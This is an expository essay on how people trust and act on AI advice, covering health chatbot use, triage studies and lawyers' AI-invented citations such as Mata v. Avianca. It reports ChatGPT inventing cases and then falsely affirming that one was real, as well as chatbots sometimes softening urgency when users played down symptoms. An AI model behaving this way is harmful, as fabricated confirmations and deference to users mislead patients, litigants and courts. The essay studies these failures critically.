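Choosing an adviser in the consultant experiment also committed a person to much more than asking for advice does, because the company would act on whatever the adviser recommended. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read advice from three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, then chose which of them, if any, to use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about which adviser could act on their behalf. Someone who refuses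 to let an AI make a serious decision may therefore still ask it what to do, and its answer could influence the decision.

People's opinion of AI advice may also improve once they have used it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT and others with another participant, and the researchers truthfully told them which it was. Those who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser considerably more trustworthy and convincing. The human advisers were ordinary participants who wrote an average of 65 words each, compared with ChatGPT's 525, so the study doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot to an expert.

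The higher ratings also didn't lead to different decisions. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no adviser, and none of these differences was statistically significant. When they suggested an amount, ChatGPT and the human advisers both averaged about £36, so even people who followed their adviser closely would have given similar sums.

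## Asking chatbots for medical and personal advice

People who say they would rather hear from a doctor or a lawyer often ask a chatbot first, because it is cheap and answers at once. Surveys and usage records show that many people ask chatbots about medication doses, debts and immigration papers, so they don't use them only for trivial matters. These sources contain much less information about what people do with the answers.

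### What people ask and why

KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, polled a representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March. In the previous year, 29% had asked an AI tool about their physical health and 16% about their mental health, and 32% had asked about at least one. Far more had consulted a health professional (80%) or a search engine (68%), although search engines now often show AI summaries. Many of those who asked AI only wanted general information about a symptom or condition. But 16% of all adults, more than half of those who had asked about their physical health, had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care.

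In a poll taken in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. Healthcare Dive reports that in a December survey by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, three in five US adults said they had asked AI about health in the past three months. KFF explains how it drew its samples and doesn't sell a chatbot, so its lower figures are safer to rely on.

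Conversation records show a similar range of subjects. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health care. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, examined about 639,000 conversations and found that in roughly 6% of them, users asked what they should do about something in their personal lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Users asked about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, among other things.

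Shao and colleagues found many serious tasks in 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. A language model rated each task on their scale of criticality. About a third of the conversations contained no task to rate. Of the rest, 44% were "consequential" and 12% "high-stakes". Legal and financial guidance ranked highest, with about 24% of its conversations rated high-stakes.

Personal health and lifestyle guidance ranked second from the bottom, below creative writing. This may be partly because the scale gives weight to whether anyone besides the user will see the result. A question about a lump or a missed pill is private, so it can score low even when a wrong answer could injure someone. The scale was designed with work in mind, and it probably understates the stakes of conversations about health.

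The ratings are also rough. Anthropic (2026) ran the analysis for the researchers and had no say over their conclusions, but nobody could read the conversations to check the model's ratings. Shao and colleagues had tested each question on ten public conversations and reworded it until the model's ratings matched their own on all ten. Because the questions were reworded to fit those ten conversations, the match is only weak evidence that the model was accurate on the quarter of a million it later rated.

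Speed was the most common reason for asking AI about health. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said a major reason was wanting quick information or support, and 36% said a major reason was being more comfortable looking things up privately. The cost of seeing a professional was a major reason for 19% of users, and 18% said the same about having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 29% gave cost as a major reason and 38% gave lack of a provider or appointment. Cost was a major reason for 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000.

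Most of those who asked about physical health (58%) later saw a professional, as did 42% of those who asked about mental health. So about 12% of all adults had asked AI about their physical health and not seen a professional afterward. Some of them probably had a minor illness, such as a cold, that went away. KFF didn't ask how serious each problem was, so its figures can't show whether people skipped the doctor mainly when little was at stake.

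### Whether people are more careful with serious questions

Several recent studies compare attitudes to AI across subjects, with mixed results. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat on each of five subjects, including health and law, but only 38% trusted them on personal relationships. This doesn't fit a simple pattern of trust falling as the stakes rise, which would predict lower trust on health and law. Respondents may have trusted the models less on relationships because they think a chatbot can't know their partner the way it can know the law.

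Other studies do find more caution about medicine. In an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants trusted medical answers less than answers about mathematics or gardening. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) asked how comfortable people were relying on a language model instead of an ordinary search for five health-related tasks. They were least comfortable with medical questions, and preferred the model only for emotional companionship. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, found no significant difference between high and low stakes in which judgments about the advice predicted people's trust in it or their intention to rely on it. People could still have trusted all the advice less at high stakes, even if the same judgments predicted their trust.

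Lower trust also doesn't guarantee less influence. Landes, Francis and Everett found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that participants considered human advisers more trustworthy than language models but changed their minds just as much after advice from either. But few participants adopted moral advice when the researchers justified it badly, according to *Tailored to you* (2026).

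In Shao and colleagues' data, conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones. Users took the output without changing it in 21% of the most trivial tasks and 13% of the high-stakes ones. They concentrated on asking for explanations in 21% of high-stakes tasks, compared with 11% in the tier just below.

This is the best evidence from ordinary use for the reassuring view, and the researchers interpret it as a sign that people engage more deeply when more is at stake. But the tasks themselves could explain some of it, since a contract takes more turns to draft than a birthday message and needs more changes to fit the user's circumstances, however careful the user is. Asking Claude to explain its answer is also a weak check if the explanation contains the same mistake. And someone who asks about a symptom has no draft to edit, and makes the important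 decision, whether to act on the answer, after the conversation ends.

### What people did after a conversation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, recruited 2,302 people in the United Kingdom for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a health, work or relationship problem of their own, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Everyone knew the advice came from AI and had been told to treat it with caution. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to answer more questions.

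Of the participants who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving GPT-4o details about the participant beforehand raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The researchers measured the stakes by having a language model rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each recommended action was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% of the time even in the highest-stakes categories. The estimated effect of stakes was slightly negative, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The researchers conclude that users did not adjust their reliance to the stakes.

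That conclusion is a little too strong, because the severity of the problem made some difference. People with moderately severe problems followed the advice most often, and those who called their problem very severe followed it least often, at 62%. Advice on a severe problem may itself be low-stakes, such as a suggestion to take a walk or write down one's worries, and ratings of the problem's severity and the advice's stakes were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.18). The study also contained little risky advice. So few people received advice in the "very high" category that the researchers left seven of them off their graph, and they describe most of the issues as relatively low-stakes. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether someone would stop taking a heart drug because a chatbot suggested it.

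Participants who followed the advice were also not necessarily relying on it too much, because very little of it seems to have been bad. A second model, trained on ratings from clinicians, career coaches and counselors, screened each message before participants saw it. The researchers estimate that without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have received at least one potentially harmful message. If a professional who never erred charged $100, paying to avoid a 1% risk would be worthwhile only if bad advice would cost the person more than $10,000. Someone who stood to lose less than that could reasonably follow the advice whether the stakes were low or high. But the filter screened for dangerous advice, and advice to take a particular job can be safe but still wrong for the person who follows it.

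These results are self-reported. Some participants may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they would, or because they had already planned to do the same thing. The high rate in the control group, whose members had only talked about their hobbies, suggests that it was easy to answer yes to the question.

The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice were more likely to say it had helped, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Longer use may not improve well-being either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people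 who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who discussed politics, a difference that would be hard to notice.

### Telling good medical answers from bad ones

If people follow most advice, it matters a lot whether they can recognize the bad advice. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly.

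Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers, and the researchers then sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 98 people read a selection of answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, about what chance would produce. They were equally confident whether they guessed right or wrong.

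In another experiment, 96 people judged the answers without knowing who had written them. Trust and willingness to follow are on a five-point scale.

| Answer from | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the inaccurate answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three types of answer, so the errors did little or nothing to discourage them.

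The study is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than its title suggests, because of how the physicians graded the answers. An answer counted as inaccurate if most of the four physicians said "maybe" or worse, so it could be labeled inaccurate without being dangerous. Three of the four later graded the doctors' answers too, knowing which answers came from AI, and rated the AI answers much less accurate. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been about as good as the doctors', in which case participants were right to rate them similarly.

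The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, so they had nothing to lose. GPT-3 is now a very old model, too. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models because these also make mistakes in fluent prose. It seems plausible that those mistakes are still hard to spot, but newer models should make far fewer of them than GPT-3, whose answers physicians graded as inaccurate 44% of the time.

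### When people have to describe the case themselves

A patient in a real consultation has to decide what to mention, which someone reading a finished answer does not. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied the whole exchange in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 preprint that later appeared in Nature Medicine. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

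When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the models' knowledge did not reach users. Users often left out details that a doctor would have asked about. The models also suggested several possible conditions, and users did not reliably pick the right one. A model's score on a medical exam can therefore be a poor guide to how often its users reach the wrong answer.

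Newer models may narrow this gap if they ask better questions. The Oxford experiment used models from 2024, and users in late 2026 have much stronger ones. But even a stronger model can do little about a symptom the user never mentions unless it asks about it.

### Urgent cases and newer models

Researchers have tested more recent systems mainly on triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

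ChatGPT Health recommended waiting up to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). Those responses covered only four cases and two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In another test, on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it recognized the emergency in all 128 responses. It was too cautious with minor problems, recommending a doctor's visit for 65% of patients who could have stayed at home.

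In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the test itself had caused some of the failures. The original prompt required a single letter from A to D and did not allow the chatbot to ask questions. They gave the same cases to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the format. The table shows how often the systems recommended too little urgency in the four emergency cases.

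| System and format | Too little urgency |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, all 16 variations of each case | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| ChatGPT Health, basic version of each case | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Six other models, original prompt | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| Six other models, patient-style message, one-letter answer | 21% |
| Six other models, patient-style message, free answer | 50% |

Every answer counted in the last row's 50% told the patient to get care the same day, though the figure looks as bad as the original result. The researchers scored this advice as a failure because the correct answer was to go to an emergency department immediately. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient first had to check or report, and in a real conversation the patient could have replied. Whether same-day advice is a failure depends on the patient. An afternoon's delay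 could matter a great deal in a worsening asthma attack.

Other tests also give mixed but mostly better results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time and generally recognized emergencies. The cases differ too much to show how fast models are improving. In all these tests, researchers or clinicians had already selected the relevant facts, and the Oxford results suggest that ordinary users would do worse with the same models.

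### When the user doesn't know the stakes

People can rely less on a chatbot when more is at stake only if they know how much is at stake, and people who ask about a symptom are often trying to find that out. One of the emergencies in Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who felt very thirsty, urinated often and was slightly nauseated but could still sip water. Someone could easily mistake that for a stomach bug. They would then think little was at stake, and reasonably see no reason to treat the chatbot's answer with special care.

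Sixteen percent of adults have used AI to help decide whether to seek care. These users are partly asking the chatbot how serious their problem is. If it wrongly tells them that the problem can wait, they lose the main reason to check its answer, so higher stakes can't make them more cautious. By contrast, a nurse using a machine-translated consent form knows that the form is serious even if the translation is wrong.

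The user's view of the problem can also affect the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks in which friends or relatives played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were reasonable, these remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range physicians considered acceptable. In clear cases, the remarks had no significant effect. Still, people who already think a symptom is trivial may get slightly more support for that belief than they should.

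A chatbot's stated confidence gives users little warning that its advice is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked the chatbots to rate their confidence in each recommendation. They missed 23 emergencies and expressed high confidence each time, as they did in 95.6% of all answers. Built-in warnings can also be inconsistent. ChatGPT Health showed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses to one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none of the 16 responses when the message also included normal laboratory results that were irrelevant to the danger.

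The stakes can also be unclear outside medicine. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word a reply to a landlord may not realize that the reply could affect their rights in a later dispute.

### People who can't easily see a professional

Critics of this kind of use can point to missed emergencies and to people's inability to recognize bad answers. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes chatbots as helpful for low-stakes uses such as explaining medical jargon or preparing questions for an appointment. Limiting chatbots to these uses is sensible for someone who has an appointment, but it offers very little to people who can't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic found users who told Claude they had turned to AI for that reason.

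Both views can be right under the cost model. Suppose that missing an emergency costs $200,000, that a chatbot misses 8% of emergencies while a doctor misses 2%, and that seeing the doctor costs $150 in fees and lost time. The table gives the expected cost of each choice for two symptoms, leaving out the cost of unnecessary care.

| Chance that the symptom is an emergency | Ignore it | Follow the chatbot | See a doctor |
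|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | $400 | $32 | $158 |
| 1 in 20 | $10,000 | $800 | $350 |

With these invented figures, the doctor is the better choice once the chance of an emergency exceeds 1 in 80. If the visit costs $600, because the patient has no insurance and would lose a day's pay, the threshold rises to 1 in 20. A person with less money can therefore be right to rely on a chatbot for symptoms that would justify a visit for someone else. If no doctor is available, the chatbot is better than ignoring the symptom, just as a translation app can be better than no translation. But using these thresholds requires estimating the chance of an emergency, which people without medical training may judge badly.

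The 8% is also optimistic, because it holds only if patients get as much out of a chatbot as researchers do. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group used their usual methods, such as searching online, and did just as well as the people using chatbots. If that is still true of current models, a chatbot is no worse than what people did before, but most of the savings in the table disappear, since people without a chatbot would realistically have looked for advice elsewhere rather than ignored the symptom. The case for chatbots as a substitute for care therefore depends heavily on whether newer models help ordinary users more than a web search does.

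Lack of access to care also explains only part of the use. About four in five of the AI users KFF surveyed did not name cost as a major reason, and about as many did not name the lack of a provider or appointment. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) emphasizes that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours. But a clinic that opens for 50 hours a week is closed for 70% of the week, so the figure would be the same if people asked at random times. The report also gives a figure of nearly 600,000 health messages a week from underserved rural communities. This is better evidence that people use ChatGPT where care is far away, but it doesn't show how many would otherwise have seen a doctor.

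For people who could see a professional but want a quick answer, the risk of asking a chatbot depends on what they do next. Asking a chatbot at midnight and calling the doctor in the morning carries little risk unless the problem is an emergency. KFF found that 41% of users said a major reason they used AI was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. For these users, an overly cautious chatbot leads to some unnecessary appointments, while a falsely reassuring one can keep a sick person at home.

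## Lawyers who file citations that a chatbot invented

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom may not know how serious the problem is, and they often can't check the answer quickly. A lawyer who cites a past decision in a court filing knows that a false citation can damage the client's case and the lawyer's own career, and can look the decision up in a minute or two. In the cost model, *L* is large, *c* is small and *d* is close to 1, at least when the cited decision doesn't exist. Yet courts have now dealt with more than 2,000 cases in which someone relied on material that AI had made up.

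### How a chatbot invents a case

American lawyers cite decisions in a fixed format, such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The numbers refer to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, and the brackets give the court and year. A language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so after training on many citations it can easily produce a new one with plausible names, a suitable court and a page number in the right range. Nothing in this process checks that the case exists unless the software also looks it up. *Varghese* does not exist, and Judge Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that the cited page belongs to a real decision by a different court.

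A lawyer can check a citation by searching for it in CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, or in a paid service such as Westlaw. An invented citation will normally bring up nothing or the wrong case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) also lists errors that take longer to find because the lawyer has to read the decision: wrong page references, altered quotations and real cases that don't support the claim. When the researchers tested whether AI could do this checking, GPT-5 with access to legal searches found 84.4% of the errors in a set of 1,300 passages, but judging by its scores, only about four in ten of its warnings were correct.

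Liu and colleagues also gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The last column below is approximate because it uses the independence formula applied earlier to translated documents.

| Model | Invented citations | Chance of at least one in ten citations |
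|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 49% |

Newer models may do better than GPT-5.1, but the reversal after 2024 shows that a lawyer can't assume each release will be more reliable than the last.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had about 30 years' experience, but in state courts. He was not admitted to practice in the federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filings.

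The firm's research service, Fastcase, gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, then asked for supporting cases, "specific holdings" and "more cases". ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts, and Schwartz quoted them without having the full text of any decision. LoDuca checked the brief for style but read none of the cases it cited. He signed it under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1.

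Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the brief. The judge could not find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to supply copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got extra time by falsely saying that he was on vacation. On April 25 he submitted what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight of the decisions. Schwartz had compiled them, and ChatGPT had invented six of them. The text of *Varghese* began with a claim over one man's death, switched to another man who had missed a flight because of overbooking, and stopped without a conclusion.

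On May 4 Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, and on May 25 Schwartz first admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT. On June 22 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to send the ruling to Mata and to every real judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had owned up soon after Avianca or the court questioned the cases.

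Schwartz admitted that he had searched for *Varghese*, which was the right check, and failed to find it, apparently before the brief was filed and certainly before he compiled the supposed copies. He testified that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. A check protects people only if they believe the result, and someone who is sure that a tool can't invent cases will look for another explanation. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that it was. This was hardly a check, because a model that can invent a case can just as easily produce a false confirmation that the case exists.

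### Counting the failures

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 cases in the database as of October 12, of which 1,492 were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587.

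The other cases come from dozens of countries. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) reports that a British barrister's separate tracker had 76 confirmed or suspected UK cases by September. Charlotin told Robert that the database covers the United States especially well because court information is more accessible there, so the American share doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless.

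Many people without a lawyer can't easily check a chatbot's citations, much like a nurse with a translation in an unfamiliar language. Liu and colleagues note that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. The lawyers' cases are a better test of whether experts check when the stakes are high. Vaquill counted 4 lawyers' cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12.

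Most of these lawyers received fairly mild treatment. Only 116 of the 587 American entries record a professional sanction, and 158 record a payment, with a median of $3,000. The largest payment was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The fake cases had been deleted from the filing but the statements of law remained, which the court called a coverup.

Courts have also suspended some lawyers. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended an immigration lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about the use of AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals then imposed a matching suspension from the immigration courts (Mullane (2026), in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*). In November, Ohio's supreme court suspended a lawyer indefinitely, partly for dishonesty about four invented cases and partly for neglecting clients and other misconduct, according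 to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

These counts don't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings they prepared with AI and checked properly. The 587 failures would be about 1 in 170 if American lawyers had filed 100,000 documents prepared with AI, but about 1 in 17,000 if they had filed 10 million. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives some indication of how common AI use is, reporting that Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. That figure includes people without lawyers, and it doesn't show who checked the citations.

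The number of failures is uncertain too. Charlotin warns that the database doesn't track every fake citation. A lawyer may withdraw one before any judge comments on it, and others may go unnoticed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that judges have also made mistakes because of AI errors, and that a senator criticized two of them for publishing faulty rulings.

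An exact failure rate for court filings would not show whether lawyers check more carefully when more is at stake. A lawyer might do so by checking every citation in a brief and none in an informal memo, but only a mistake in the brief could reach the database. Researchers would need to compare how the same lawyers check both kinds of work. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 40% of respondents who opposed using generative AI in their daily work named accuracy as their main concern. Some professionals evidently avoid the tools because of errors, but that figure doesn't show how the others verify what they use, or whether avoiding AI made anyone's work worse.

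Researchers could audit a random sample of court filings, which would at least show how often filings contain invented citations. In science, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented.

### What lawyers say went wrong

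Lawyers often blame a lack of time, as in three cases that Liu and colleagues cite. Deadlines also made people less accurate in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. But a lack of time doesn't explain *Mata* well, because Schwartz had already obtained a one-month extension. Checking citations also takes little time compared with writing the brief.

Delegation is another common explanation. LoDuca trusted a colleague of more than 25 years and asked no questions about the research. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said the brief had arrived at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Having several lawyers on a brief may therefore give less protection against false citations than it seems to, if each assumes that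 another has checked it.

Schwartz mainly explained that he thought ChatGPT was finding real cases somewhere. Castel rejected part of this account, and lawyers facing sanctions have a reason to say they were mistaken rather than careless. The risk is also well known by now. However, the belief that the tool searches a database is closer to the truth than it was in 2023, because many legal products now retrieve real documents before answering. Retrieval makes invented material less common but does not eliminate it. An older test by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found that specialist legal tools made things up for at least one in six queries. In April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool from the publisher of Westlaw.

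Finding that some citations are real can make lawyers less likely to check others. Schwartz had found two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, which may have encouraged him to assume that the rest existed. At GPT-4o's fabrication rate of 1.23%, a lawyer who looked up 50 citations would have a better than even chance of finding that all were real, and might then stop checking.

A lawyer who underestimates *p* may skip checking citations even when the stakes are very high. Suppose checking ten citations costs $150 of a lawyer's time. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the check is worthwhile if an invented case would cost more than about $300. A lawyer who believes that only one ten-citation brief in a thousand contains an invented case would skip the check unless more than $150,000 was at risk.

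Some lawyers file bad citations even though they know about the problem. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. In June 2026, Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* that other lawyers had replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them. These lawyers knew that a court was watching, so neither a lack of warning nor low stakes can explain why they didn't check more thoroughly.

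### Whether sanctions and court rules help

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to stop many lawyers from making similar mistakes. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) later called that assumption naive. Some judges have concluded that lighter sanctions were not deterring people. But lawyers' use of AI probably grew quickly, and Charlotin started the database only in April 2025, so it may be missing more early cases than recent ones. The count could therefore have risen even if the average user had become more careful.

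The number of new cases has fallen recently. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November 23. The fourth quarter is incomplete, and some decisions may take time to reach the database. Liu and colleagues described the problem in June as growing steadily, but they plotted a running total, which can't fall. Charlotin largely attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is fairly small, "all things considered".

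The available counts don't show cases involving lawyers falling faster than cases involving people representing themselves. They should have if fear of suspension were responsible, because only lawyers have a license to lose. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) counted 257 American cases involving lawyers and 412 involving people representing themselves as of early March 2026, so lawyers made up 38% of the two groups. Lawyers made up about 41% of the cases added between then and October 12. This is only weak evidence against a deterrent effect, because the two counts used slightly different definitions and lawyers' use of AI may have grown faster.

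Sanctions may also do more to encourage lawyers to admit false citations afterward than to check citations before filing. Vaquill cites two appeals courts that said they would probably, or might, have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what happened. The client can lose far more than the lawyer pays. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York judge ended a case over false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them.

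Courts disagree about whether they need special rules for AI. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered making lawyers certify how they had used AI, but decided against it. According to LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are*, Florida has added AI to its professional conduct rules and California is considering doing so. The article argues that lawyers' existing duty to supervise people and tools is enough. In federal court, anyone who signs a filing already certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law.

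No study seems to have compared courts that have special AI rules with courts that don't. A certificate might remind a busy lawyer to look up the citations, and a disclosure could help a judge choose which filings to examine closely. Neither would help much when a lawyer sincerely believes the cases are real. LoDuca had not opened any of the cases when he declared under penalty of perjury that his filing was true and correct.
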